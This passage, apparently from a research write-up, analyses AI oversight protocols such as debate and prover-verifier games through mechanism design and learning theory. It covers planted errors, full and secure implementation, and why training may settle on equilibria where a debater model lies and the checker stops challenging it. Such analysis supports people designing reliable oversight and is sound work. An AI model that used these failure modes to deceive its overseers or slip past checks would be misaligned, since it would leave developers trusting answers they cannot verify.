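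The forced errors must be unpredictable. The solver prepares a correct and an incorrect result and publishes a hash of each, a short code that doesn't reveal the result. A random draw then determines which one the solver must submit. The draw combines a secret number that the solver chose in advance with data from the next block, so neither the solver nor the customer can predict it. Verifiers learn the outcome only after they have decided whether to challenge. If the draw forced an error, the solver reveals the correct result, so the customer still gets it.

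### How often to plant an error

If a verifier pays *k* for each check, wins a jackpot *J* for finding a planted error, and a fraction *r* of results contain one, checking is worthwhile when

*r* × *J* ≥ *k*.

If a check costs $2 and one result in 1,000 contains a planted error, the jackpot must be at least $2,000. The verifier then spends $2,000 on 1,000 checks and finds one planted error on average. (Teutsch and Reitwießner write that the jackpot should be the fair payment for a check times the error rate, but it has to be the payment divided by the rate.)

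The jackpot has to be larger if several verifiers find the same error. When *k* verifiers report it, each receives *J*/2^(*k*−1), so two verifiers get half the jackpot each and three get a quarter each. This rule stops one person from earning more by reporting the error under several names, but the jackpot in the example must then be $4,000 if each verifier expects one other to report the error.

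Rare jackpots also make a verifier's income uneven. A verifier has a 37% chance of finding no planted error in 1,000 checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect that verifiers may want higher pay to compensate, and estimate that verification would cost customers 5 to 50 times as much as the computation itself.

A developer who trains Bob with rewards instead of money would face a similar problem. If one debate in a thousand contained a planted error, about 90% of batches of 100 debates would contain none, and Bob would learn nothing about finding errors from those batches. Planting errors more often and giving a smaller reward for finding each one would provide a steadier training signal.

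In the earlier version of the checking game where a check lowers Bob's payoff by 0.22, checking is worthwhile if at least 10% of the answers are wrong. In equilibrium, Alice's lies make up that 10%.

Planted errors can replace those lies. If the developer inserts errors in slightly more than 10% of the answers and Bob can't tell them apart from Alice's lies, he does best to check every time. Alice then does best to be honest in the remaining answers. The developer knows which errors are planted and can remove them afterwards, so uncaught lies would fall from 9% of answers to zero in equilibrium. The developer must also leave the planted errors out of Alice's reward, or training would penalise her for errors she didn't choose to make.

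The drawback is that Bob checks every answer instead of 9% of them. If the developer could require checks, checking a random 10% of answers would be enough to keep Alice honest, because a lie would then earn her 0.98 on average, less than the 1 she gets for honesty. But Bob could follow such a rule without looking closely. If some answers contain planted errors, careless checking earns him less reward. The developer can also use the share of planted errors he finds to estimate his accuracy, which it can't do from debates with an honest Alice.

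This works only if the planted errors are as hard to detect as real ones. In TrueBit, any wrong result will do, even a random number, because verifiers see only a hash and can't tell whether a result is wrong without redoing the computation. In a debate, Bob reads the argument itself. If the developer's errors are cruder than the ones Alice could write, he can earn the full reward by learning to spot only crude errors, and his score on them will overstate how well he would catch hers.

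## One honest equilibrium or only honest equilibria

Planting errors changes the rules of the game to remove one unwanted equilibrium, in which Bob never looks for lies. *Mechanism design*, a branch of economics, is the study of how to choose rules that produce a desired outcome when the players have information the designer lacks and care only about their own payoffs. Auctions and voting systems are standard examples. Oversight protocols also fit this description, because the debaters may know whether an answer is correct when the judge doesn't.

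Rules *partially implement* a goal if, whatever the facts are, some equilibrium leads to the wanted outcome. They *fully implement* it if, in addition, no equilibrium leads to any other outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask for something close to full implementation, since they count a protocol as successful only if Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. Paying the two reviewers only when their verdicts match achieves only partial implementation, because it is an equilibrium for both to report honestly but also for both to approve every program.

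### What the revelation principle leaves out

Suppose each reviewer earns 1 when the verdicts match, and add a rule that lets either of them demand an expert test of the program. If one does, matching no longer counts. A wrong verdict then earns 0, and a right one earns 1, or 2 if the other reviewer was wrong. Now the reviewers can't both approve a flawed program in equilibrium, because either could reject it, demand the test and earn 2 instead of 1. Giving the right verdict and demanding the test always earns more than giving the wrong verdict, so both verdicts are right in every equilibrium. In one of these equilibria, both reviewers are honest and nobody ever demands a test.

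The *revelation principle* lets designers ignore extra moves like this one. For any rules and any equilibrium under them, a designer can build a *direct mechanism*, in which players only report what they know and the mechanism makes their equilibrium moves for them. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, because a false report would only trigger moves the player could already have made under the old rules.

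If the designer starts from the equilibrium in which no tests are run, the direct mechanism asks each reviewer whether the program is flawed, pays them if they agree, and never runs a test. This is the original game, so the reviewers can again approve everything in equilibrium. The revelation principle preserves the honest equilibrium but doesn't rule out others. Here only the option to run a test had ruled them out, and the direct mechanism drops that option because it goes unused in equilibrium.

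### A dominant strategy with a bad equilibrium

Making honesty a dominant strategy doesn't solve the problem either. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is weakly dominant, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they would pay.

Suppose the item is worth 10 to Carol and 6 to Dan. If both bid honestly, Carol wins and pays 6. Now suppose Carol bids 0 and Dan bids 20. Dan gets the item for nothing, so he can't do better. Carol could win only by bidding more than 20, and she would then pay 20 for something worth 10 to her. These bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though Dan wins and values the item less. The same happens whenever Dan bids more than 10 and Carol bids less than 6.

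Dan's bid is risky because if Carol bid 15 by accident, he would pay 15 for an item worth 6 to him. Trembling-hand perfection therefore rules out this equilibrium. However, *Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) cites laboratory experiments, including some on second-price auctions, in which very few people bid or reported their true values even though doing so was a dominant strategy.

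A stricter standard, *secure implementation*, has two requirements. First, each player must have a dominant strategy, and these strategies must together produce the desired outcome. Second, every Nash equilibrium must produce that outcome.

Suppose that honesty is dominant in a direct mechanism, and consider any Nash equilibrium. Each player's report must earn exactly as much as honesty would, because the report is a best response and honesty is dominant. A bad equilibrium can therefore exist only where every player is indifferent between their own report and the truth. Saijo and colleagues prove that secure implementation is possible exactly when honesty is dominant and, whenever all players are indifferent in this way, the outcome is the same as if everyone had been honest. They call this second condition the rectangular property.

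The auction lacks this property. When Dan bids 20, Carol loses whether she bids 0 or her honest 10. When Carol bids 0, Dan wins for free whether he bids 20 or his honest 6. If only one of them switches to an honest bid, that bidder gains nothing, but if both switched, Carol would win.

The checking game passes the test if the outcome of interest is whether Alice's answer is true. When Alice lies and Bob skips the check, Alice would earn the same by being honest, but Bob would gain 2 by checking, so this isn't an equilibrium.

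Saijo and colleagues also show that their result holds when players' choices are correlated. This is useful for oversight because two debaters trained from the same weights may well make correlated choices.

Secure implementation is harder when the decision is yes or no. Saijo and colleagues prove that no rule for approving a project can be secure and always choose the option with the higher total value to the players, even if the designer can pay or charge them. A veto rule, under which the project goes ahead only if everyone agrees, can be secure because the designer accepts a rejection in every case. The designer of an oversight protocol makes a similar concession by letting it reject a true answer when the argument for it is too fragile.

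### Maskin's theorem

The economist Eric Maskin identified monotonicity as the main condition for full implementation in Nash equilibrium. A goal is *monotonic* if it still selects the same outcome after the facts change, as long as the change doesn't make any player rank that outcome lower against any alternative.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) summarises the proof that this condition is necessary. If an outcome is an equilibrium outcome under the old facts, no player can reach anything they prefer by changing only their own strategy. If nobody ranks the outcome lower under the new facts, that remains true, so the outcome is still an equilibrium outcome, and a bad one if the goal now calls for something else.

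The reviewers in the matching game care only about money, whether a program is flawed or sound. If their pay depends only on what they report, the two cases are the same game, so any equilibrium in which they approve a sound program is also an equilibrium when the program is flawed. This is true of every such payment scheme, however many reviewers the developer hires.

The problem is worse in a zero-sum debate if the judge rewards the debaters using only their messages and can't check any facts. A debate about a true claim is then the same game as a debate about a false one, so Alice's equilibrium payoff is the same in both. Even partial implementation is impossible. Debate avoids this because the reward also depends on something the judge can check, such as whether 15 is prime. The expert test does the same for the reviewers.

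Maskin also proved that with three or more players, monotonicity is sufficient if the goal satisfies *no veto power*. This condition requires that if all players but one have the same favourite outcome, the goal selects it.

In the standard proof, every player reports the facts. If all but one agree, the rules follow the majority, and the player who disagrees can't gain if the majority is right. With two players, a disagreement doesn't reveal who is lying. If Alice reports that a claim is true and Bob reports that it is false, the rules must reward neither, because either could be lying. But in a zero-sum game, withholding a reward from one player gives it to the other.

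The no-veto-power condition doesn't help with two players either, because "all players but one" is then a single player. The goal would have to select each player's favourite outcome, but debaters want opposite outcomes. Most oversight protocols have two players, so Maskin's sufficient conditions don't apply to them. Their designers have to rely on the judge's checks, zero-sum payoffs or the order of play.

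### Mechanisms that work in stages

John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that rules can implement many more goals if the players move in stages and only subgame-perfect equilibria count. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Oliver Hart and Moore. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but a court can't tell which. The goal is for the buyer to pay the true value.

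This goal isn't monotonic. A sale at 10 is the wanted outcome when the good is worth 10, and neither party ranks it lower when the good is worth 14. The following rules nevertheless implement the goal:

1. The buyer announces a value. If it is 14, the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If the buyer announces 10, the seller can accept 10 or challenge the announcement.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets both the 6 and the fine.
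4. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer announces 10. If the seller challenges, the buyer gets 14 − 6 − 9 = −1 by accepting the offer and 7 − 9 = −2 by refusing it, so the buyer accepts. The seller then gets 15 instead of 10, and so has a reason to challenge. A buyer who expects this announces 14 and gets 0 instead of −1.

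Now suppose the good really is worth 10. If the seller challenged an honest buyer, the buyer would end up with 10 − 6 − 9 = −5 by accepting and 5 − 9 = −4 by refusing. The buyer would refuse, and the seller would get −4 instead of 10, so the seller doesn't challenge.

These rules still have a bad Nash equilibrium. In it, the buyer always announces 10 and would refuse any offer, so the seller never challenges. Subgame perfection rules this out because refusing costs the buyer 1 when the good is worth 14. The mechanism works only if such threats are not credible.

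### What a slight doubt does

Aghion and colleagues then assume that the buyer and seller each see a signal of the good's value that is occasionally wrong. In one version, the seller's signal is wrong about 1% of the time and the buyer's is wrong far less often. Suppose the good is equally likely to be worth 10 or 14. If the seller's signal indicates 14 but an honest buyer announces 10, the odds are 200 to 1 that the buyer is right.

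The seller therefore shouldn't challenge. But then a buyer whose signal indicates 14 can announce 10 and save 4, so honest reporting isn't an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues prove that even if the players randomise, no sequence of equilibria approaches honest play as the errors become rarer.

With a different pattern of errors, the bad equilibrium also meets the stricter standard of sequential equilibrium. The buyer always announces 10 and would take any challenge as a sign that the seller's signal indicated 10. Given that belief, the buyer does best to refuse the offer. The seller never challenges in this equilibrium, so nothing contradicts the belief.

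They also prove a general result for games with finitely many facts and strategies. If any rules implement a non-monotonic goal in subgame-perfect equilibrium, some arbitrarily small doubt about the facts creates a bad sequential equilibrium. Stages let rules implement goals beyond Maskin's limit, but only if the players share exact knowledge of the facts.

*Robustness of Subgame Perfect Implementation*, a 2016 Bank of England working paper, argues that this result allows for too many kinds of doubt, because people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else. That argument is less helpful for debate, where the doubt concerns facts about the world and either debater might know more.

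### Laboratory tests

*Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) tested a mechanism of this type with people trading for money. The seller could make a costly effort to raise the value of a good, and both sides knew the resulting value. The buyer then announced a value, which determined the price, and the seller could challenge it. If the seller did, the buyer paid a fine and received a counter-offer that only a buyer who had lied should accept. For example, if a buyer announced 100 for a good worth 200, the counter-offer might be 105. If the buyer refused the counter-offer, the seller also paid a fine and there was no trade.

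In theory, buyers should always have told the truth, but they typically understated the value slightly, and sellers rarely challenged these small lies. When sellers did challenge them, buyers refused about 80% of the counter-offers, so both sides paid fines and lost the trade. Given the choice, most pairs opted out of the mechanism.

Fehr and colleagues tried two changes to the mechanism. The first gave buyers a stronger incentive to be honest. Small lies became less common, but buyers still refused many counter-offers, and some overstated the value because they feared the seller would challenge an honest announcement. Pairs kept this version only 35% of the time. The second change made the fines much smaller. Buyers then told the truth 34.5% of the time and refused 65% of counter-offers after small lies, and pairs kept the mechanism 36% of the time.

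After a small lie, refusing the counter-offer always cost the buyer money. Random mistakes don't explain the refusals, because buyers making random mistakes would also have accepted offers they should have refused. Fehr and colleagues think buyers saw the challenge as hostile and retaliated. By then the buyer had already paid the fine, so retaliating cost little. In the example with values of 14 and 10, a lying buyer who refuses loses 1 and lowers the seller's payoff by 17.

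A questionnaire given two weeks before the experiment supports this explanation. Buyers who scored high on willingness to retaliate were more likely to tell small lies, perhaps because they expected sellers to be afraid to challenge them.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2014) ran a separate experiment on Moore and Repullo's mechanism, reported in *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*. They also found that the mechanism often failed to produce honest reports, even when both sides knew the value exactly. They attribute this to participants' beliefs that their trading partners were irrational.

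The later published version of the first study, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), is more encouraging. It used a model of retaliation to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency. Mechanisms with stages can therefore work with real people, but only if the designer knows how those people depart from the theory.

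### Sorting the oversight theorems

Several oversight theorems imply something about every equilibrium, even though they aren't stated in terms of equilibria. If a player has a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff against every opponent, that player gets at least that payoff in every Nash equilibrium, because otherwise they would switch to that strategy. The first three rows of the table use this argument and assume that each theorem's conditions hold.

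| Protocol | Equilibria covered | What is true in them |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between players with unlimited computing power | Every Nash equilibrium | The correct side wins |
| Doubly-efficient debate with random human answers | Every Nash equilibrium | The correct side wins at least 3/5 of the time |
| Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol | Every Nash equilibrium | Alice's answer is right |
| Prover-estimator debate | Every approximate equilibrium with Alice leading | Alice is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions |
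| Prover-verifier game, verifier commits first, question comes later | Every equilibrium with the verifier leading | The protocol is complete and sound |
| Prover-verifier game, both commit together, question comes later | Some Nash equilibrium | The protocol is complete and sound |
| Hammond and Adam-Day's nip protocol | Every approximate equilibrium with the verifier leading | The two error rates add up to less than 1 |

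Proving the result for Li and colleagues' protocol takes one more step. Alice can always win by being honest, so she must always win in any Nash equilibrium. If she sometimes gave a wrong answer, Bob could win at least occasionally by sampling subclaims as the protocol prescribes, so he would not keep a strategy that always loses. Alice therefore never gives a wrong answer in any Nash equilibrium.

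This protocol comes closest to secure implementation, since honesty is also a dominant strategy for Alice. It falls short because Bob's sampling isn't dominant.

The result also weakens quickly if the players are only near an equilibrium. Suppose changing strategy could raise neither player's chance of winning by more than α. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the same argument limits Alice's wrong answers to 128α. If α is 1%, that is 128%, which is no limit. If the developer instead rewards whole batches of 293 runs, and one catch is enough for Bob to win a batch, the limit is about 2α, or 2%.

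The theorem about prover-estimator debate is stated for equilibria in which Alice leads, but it also applies to Nash equilibria between two single models. In a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, Alice gets at least as much as she could secure by leading, so a Nash equilibrium between single models is also an equilibrium with Alice leading. The same reasoning works for approximate equilibria. The theorem still doesn't cover mixtures of models.

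Anil and colleagues note that when the verifier commits first in the prover-verifier game, every equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the game where both players commit simultaneously. Having the verifier commit first therefore removes bad equilibria without adding new ones, apart from the cases of infinite loss discussed earlier.

The usefulness of a result about every equilibrium depends on the property it guarantees. An approximate equilibrium of nip can still have high error rates, and in the first two rows of the table, the losing side may lie throughout the debate.

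### Which lessons apply to trained models

Players in mechanism design usually know the rules and use them to work out what to do. Training instead adjusts a model towards whatever has earned it reward, so some of these results apply to trained models more directly than others.

Maskin's argument for monotonicity doesn't depend on how players choose their strategies. If the reward for a message is the same whether a claim is true or false, nothing in the reward makes training updates favour the truth. A developer can check for this before training by asking which part of the reward would change if the claim were false.

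When honest and dishonest answers earn the same reward, training updates don't push the model towards either. A developer could therefore look for pairs of strategies that produce a wrong answer even though neither player would gain by switching to honest play.

Slight doubt may have this effect even though trained models need not reason about each other's signals. Suppose Alice is usually honest and better informed than Bob. When they disagree, she is nearly always right, so Bob gets more reward by accepting her answer than by challenging it. Training then teaches him to defer to her, and she can start to lie without him challenging her.

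Moore and Repullo's mechanism is a less reliable guide, because it depends on the buyer foreseeing a challenge and the seller foreseeing how the buyer will respond. Suppose a developer trains two models on it and the buyer starts out refusing most offers. When the good is worth 14, the seller earns −2 if it challenges and the buyer refuses, but can earn 10 by not challenging, so it learns to stop challenging. The buyer then gets no more practice at responding to challenges, and accepting would have earned it only 1 more than refusing. The models can therefore end up in the bad equilibrium even if neither has a preference for retaliation.

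Some of the devices theorists use to remove bad equilibria would also fail. In the standard proof of Maskin's theorem, if the players' reports conflict in certain ways, whoever names the largest whole number gets their favourite outcome. There is no largest whole number, so players who want different outcomes can't settle into an equilibrium there. But a model whose messages have a length limit has a largest number it can write, and training could teach every player to write it.

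Unlike an auction designer, a developer can also choose the players' starting strategies. A protocol with one honest equilibrium and several dishonest ones might still work if training starts close to the honest one and stays there. Full implementation matters most when the developer can't be sure that training will do so.

Saijo and colleagues suggest using secure mechanisms as a benchmark in experiments. If people don't behave as predicted even under a secure mechanism, weaker ones are unlikely to work. If they do, comparing it with a weaker mechanism can show why the weaker one fails. The checking game could serve the same purpose for training. Honesty is dominant in it and every equilibrium is honest, so if Alice still learned to lie, a dishonest equilibrium could not be the reason.

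## From an equilibrium that exists to one that learning finds

A guarantee that holds at every equilibrium of a protocol helps a developer only if training ends near one. Proofs that equilibria exist usually give no practical way to find them, and learning one is also hard because each player has to adjust while the other is adjusting. The most encouraging results are for zero-sum games, but many of them concern the average of the strategies the players used during training, while a developer usually deploys the final strategy.

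### Existence and computation

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. His proof uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities a little towards strategies that would earn more against the others' current play. The rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in the probabilities produce small changes in the result. A theorem from topology shows that any such rule has a fixed point, a combination of strategies that it leaves unchanged. No player can gain by switching strategies at that point, so it is an equilibrium.

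The theorem gives no way to find the fixed point. Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't reliably lead there either, because play can cycle (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*).

In the 2000s, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two-player games. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist for the same reason that a path with one end must have another. An algorithm is given one end and can compute the next step from any point, but the path may be exponentially long, and no known shortcut always works. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

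Two-player zero-sum games are much easier. To find Alice's best mixed strategy, a computer chooses probabilities p(a) for her strategies and a number *v* to

maximise *v*, such that Σ_a p(a) u(a, b) ≥ *v* for every strategy *b* of Bob's.

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the number of strategies.

That helps little when the strategies are policies. Suppose Alice sends Bob a 10-bit message and Bob sends back a 10-bit reply. Bob's strategy must specify a reply to each of the 1,024 possible messages, so he has 1,024^1,024 = 2^10,240 strategies. Some methods avoid listing whole strategies by working through the tree of possible exchanges, but a single message of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, gives that tree 2^1,000 branches.

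### Learning with low regret

A player can also learn by playing repeatedly. The player's *regret* is how much more they would have earned by using the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, in every round. If Bob won 52 of 100 debates and his best single strategy, always testing the first function, would have won 60, his regret is 8 wins, or 0.08 per debate. A *no-regret* algorithm brings the average regret towards zero whatever the opponent does.

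The standard example is multiplicative weights. Let each payoff be a probability of winning, between 0 and 1. The player gives all N strategies a weight of 1 and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a strategy with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Find out what every strategy would have earned in this round.
3. Multiply each strategy's weight by e^(η × its payoff), where η is a small positive number.

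To see why this works, let B be the total payoff of the best single strategy over T rounds and G the player's own expected total. The best strategy ends with weight e^(ηB), so all the weights together add up to at least that much. They started at N, and a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that each round multiplies the total by at most e^(η × the player's expected payoff + η²/8). Therefore

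e^(ηB) ≤ N e^(ηG + η²T/8), which gives B − G ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the average regret is then at most √(ln N / (2T)).

With 2^1000 strategies, ln N is about 693, and 3.5 million rounds bring the average regret just under 0.01. The number of rounds is manageable because it grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies. But in each round the player must update 2^1000 weights, a number with 302 digits, and know what each strategy would have earned. Gradient descent on a neural network avoids this work by adjusting a limited set of parameters, but it doesn't have the same regret bound.

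In a zero-sum game, low regret makes average play nearly optimal. Let ā be the mixture that picks a past round at random and plays Alice's strategy from that round, and let b̄ be the same for Bob. Let U be Alice's average payoff, and let r_A and r_B be the two players' average regrets. A fixed strategy *a* would have earned Alice u(a, b̄) on average, so

u(a, b̄) ≤ U + r_A for every *a*.

Bob gains exactly what Alice loses, so his low regret gives

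u(ā, b) ≥ U − r_B for every *b*.

Setting *b* to b̄ in the second line shows that ā earns at least U − r_B against b̄. By the first line, no strategy earns Alice more than U + r_A against b̄, so she can gain at most r_A + r_B by switching from ā. The same argument works for Bob. If both average regrets are 0.01, the pair of averages is a 0.02-approximate equilibrium.

This argument fails if Bob's gain isn't Alice's loss. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) cites a game with three strategies per player in which even the averages produced by multiplicative weights never converge.

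### Why the last checkpoint may be a bad one

The game with a bug in one of two functions is a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. If each player responds to what the other did in the previous round, Alice puts the bug in the function Bob didn't test, and Bob tests the function where the bug was.

| Round | Function with the bug | Function Bob tests | Result |
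|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | Bob finds it |
| 2 | Second | First | It survives |
| 3 | Second | Second | Bob finds it |
| 4 | First | Second | It survives |

Round 5 is the same as round 1. Over the four rounds, each player chooses each function half the time, which is the equilibrium. Neither has any regret, because always choosing the same function would also have won half the rounds. But if a developer stopped after round 4 and deployed that Bob as the tester, he would always check the second function, and an Alice who learned this would never lose.

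Multiplicative weights makes smaller moves but has the same problem. If Alice starts with a 51% chance of choosing the first function and Bob with 50%, each keeps reacting to the other's current probabilities and overshooting slightly. With η = 0.2, the swings at first double in size about every 140 rounds, so the probabilities reach 58% after roughly 420 rounds. Eventually each player puts nearly all the probability on one function at a time. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews results showing that averages can converge even while current play diverges, cycles or becomes chaotic.

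A developer could use the average by saving many checkpoints and picking one at random for each debate. In the example, four checkpoints of Bob are enough to make him unpredictable again. Averaging the checkpoints' parameters wouldn't work, for the reason given earlier about mixtures of networks.

Another option is to change the algorithm. *Optimistic* multiplicative weights replaces the latest payoff in the update with twice the latest payoff minus the previous one, so each player responds to what the opponent seems likely to do next. In zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, the players' current strategies then converge to that equilibrium.

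However, convergence can take a very long time. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, study games whose only equilibrium gives every strategy some probability. If the smallest of those probabilities is *m*, the worst-case convergence time grows roughly like e^(1/m), which is about 22,000 when *m* is 10% and about 10^43 when *m* is 1%. Learning slows near the edge of the strategy space, where some strategies have almost no probability.

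This is awkward for oversight, because a good protocol should have an equilibrium in which Alice almost never lies. In the zero-sum version of the checking game where checks use resources, reducing the resources each check needs lowers her equilibrium rate of lying, but it also moves the equilibrium towards the region where optimistic learning can be slowest.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues also show that strategies that are hard to exploit can still be far from equilibrium. In games with two strategies per player, at least one of T rounds produces a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain much by switching, and the possible gain shrinks roughly like 1/√T. But in some games, every pair over a long run stays far from the equilibrium probabilities. A developer who found that neither model could gain much by switching would therefore still not know whether Alice lies as rarely as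 she would in equilibrium.

### Two impossibility theorems

Outside zero-sum games, no learning rule of certain broad kinds can always reach equilibrium. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied *uncoupled* rules, in which a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even when the games are limited to those with a single equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rules that use only current strategies.

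One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players, here called Carol, Dan and Erin, who each choose between two options. Carol wants to differ from Dan, Dan from Erin, and Erin from Carol. In the only equilibrium, each player tosses a coin. Suppose Dan and Erin toss coins but Carol picks her first option 51% of the time. If Erin's payoffs were slightly different, this would be the equilibrium, so Carol's learning rule would have to leave her at 51%. Her rule can't depend on Erin's payoffs, so it must also leave her at 51% in the original game. The same argument applies to Dan and Erin, so no player corrects their own deviation, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small deviations must then grow.

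This theorem doesn't apply to debate, because debate is a two-player zero-sum game. Uncoupled rules that converge exist for such games, where each player can infer the other's payoffs from its own, and for games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding dominated strategies. Prover-verifier games in neither class aren't exempt, but the developer sets both players' rewards and can use both in each update. The gradient term for the prover's response, described in the section on who commits first, uses both rewards.

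Randomness and memory also help. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives an uncoupled procedure in which players remember the last two rounds. If everyone has just repeated their choices and a player's own choice is a best response, that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. If the game has a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises, the procedure reaches one with probability 1. But it amounts to exhaustive search. If two players have 2^1000 strategies each and there is only one pure equilibrium, each random draw by both players has a 1 in 2^2000 chance of finding it.

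*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a two-player game with three strategies each for which no deterministic, continuous learning rule meets two conditions. The first is that the rule never moves players away from an equilibrium. The second is that a single measure of progress falls whenever the players are out of equilibrium and has the same value at any two equilibria connected by a line of other equilibria. The result holds regardless of how much the players know about each other's payoffs.

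The equilibria of that game form a closed loop, while the set of all strategy pairs has no hole. A rule that met the conditions would have to shrink the whole set continuously onto the loop, which is impossible for much the same reason that nobody can push a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it.

The theorem doesn't rule out a learning rule that takes every starting point to some equilibrium. For example, the players could head straight for one equilibrium chosen in advance, but someone would first have to find it, which is the PPAD-complete problem again. In games without numerical coincidences, which are almost all games, this rule meets all of the theorem's conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use randomness. A related theorem covers approximate equilibria and a wider family of games, but it assumes that the rule never moves players who are already at an approximate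 equilibrium. The 2022 version of the work extends this related theorem to errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

The checking game has a numerical coincidence, because Bob's two options earn him the same when Alice is honest. But its equilibria form a line, which has no hole. The set of equilibria has no hole in any finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies, because mixing two of a player's equilibrium strategies gives another one. The topological argument therefore doesn't apply to debate, and neither theorem implies that debate training must fail.

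Biggar and colleagues suspect that the real obstacle to convergence is computational. They conjecture that if some rule always converged to equilibrium and a computer could work out each step quickly, P would equal PPAD, which few researchers expect. The conjecture covers even rules that need exponentially many steps. They prove similar results for two families of rules, but the general conjecture is open, and they give evidence that the usual proof methods won't settle it.

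### What a margin in favour of honesty adds

A stronger promise about honest play can make all this unnecessary. Suppose that, against every opponent, an honest answer earns Alice at least δ more than a lie. If a share p_t of her answers in round *t* are lies, constant honesty would have earned her at least δp_t more in that round. Her average regret is at least the average of these losses, so

share of lies ≤ average regret / δ.

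For example, suppose a win in the checking game scores 1 and a loss scores 0, and the developer makes sure a random 10% of answers get a check that always finds a lie. A lie then wins at most 90% of the time and honesty always wins, so δ = 0.1. If Alice's average regret is 0.01, she lies in at most 10% of her answers. If half of the answers get a check, the same regret means she lies in at most 2%.

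The bound holds even if Bob keeps changing his strategy and the players never reach an equilibrium. It limits lies over the whole of training, but a margin also improves the final strategy. If Alice chooses only between honesty and lying, and uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.04, a margin of 0.1 cuts the weight of lying relative to honesty by at least 0.4% each round. Starting from even weights, she lies less than 1% of the time after about 1,150 rounds. Her strategy doesn't cycle, because every opponent pushes her toward honesty.

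This supports Li and colleagues' claim that dominant strategies are easier to train for, but only if the margin is large. In a single run of their protocol with ρ = 4 and three rounds, a wrong answer loses at least one time in 64 against a Bob who samples as prescribed. With an average regret of 0.01, up to 64% of answers could therefore still be wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% requires an average regret of about 0.00016. If Alice has 2^1000 strategies, reaching it takes 14 billion rounds of learning instead of 3.5 million. Rewarding whole batches of 293 runs raises the margin to 0.99, so 3.5 million rounds of learning are enough again, although each one now contains 293 runs.

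When honesty is only weakly dominant, there is no margin and no such bound. If Bob never checks, Alice can lie every time and have zero regret, because her regret limits only the lies that Bob checks.

What happens when both players learn depends on where they start. Let Alice lie with probability *p* and Bob check with probability *c*. Under multiplicative weights with very small updates, her rate of honesty, 1 − *p*, grows in proportion to *pc*, and his rate of skipping, 1 − *c*, shrinks in the same proportion. Their product,

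(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*),

therefore never changes. If both rates start at 50%, the product is 1/4, so by the time Alice has stopped lying, Bob checks 75% of the time. If *p* and *c* both start at 1%, Alice stops lying much more slowly and Bob ends up checking only 2% of the time. Alice becomes honest in both cases, but the checking rate that supports her honesty is an accident of the starting point.

If honesty only guarantees a payoff, low regret ensures that a player gets close to that payoff, but not that the player is honest. In the version of doubly-efficient debate with random human answers, the honest strategy wins at least 60% of the time for a player on the correct side, so such a player with an average regret of 0.01 wins at least 59% of the time, possibly by dishonest means. If honesty is merely an equilibrium, low regret doesn't ensure even that payoff. The two reviewers who earn money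 when their verdicts match can approve every flawed program indefinitely without regret.

In prover-estimator debate, the regret of Bob, the estimator, measures how much worse he did than the best fixed strategy would have done against all the strategies that Alice, the prover, has used. The theorem guarantees that Bob has a good strategy only against one Alice strategy at a time. If Alice keeps changing hers, no fixed strategy may do well against all of them, so Bob can have low regret and still estimate badly.

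### When one player leads

Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium means solving one problem inside another, because the leader has to know how the follower would respond to each possible commitment. If the payoffs fit in a table and the leader commits to a single row, a computer can do this quickly by reading each entry once, finding the follower's best reply in each row, and picking the row that gives the leader the most. UK AISI cites the ease of solving games that fit in a table as evidence that training could find an equilibrium of prover-estimator debate, but calls the evidence weak. With 2^1000 strategies on each side, the table would have 2^2000 entries, too many for a computer to read.

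In training, the follower has to adapt again each time the leader changes. If each adaptation takes 1,000 updates and the leader needs 3.5 million rounds, the follower needs 3.5 billion updates.

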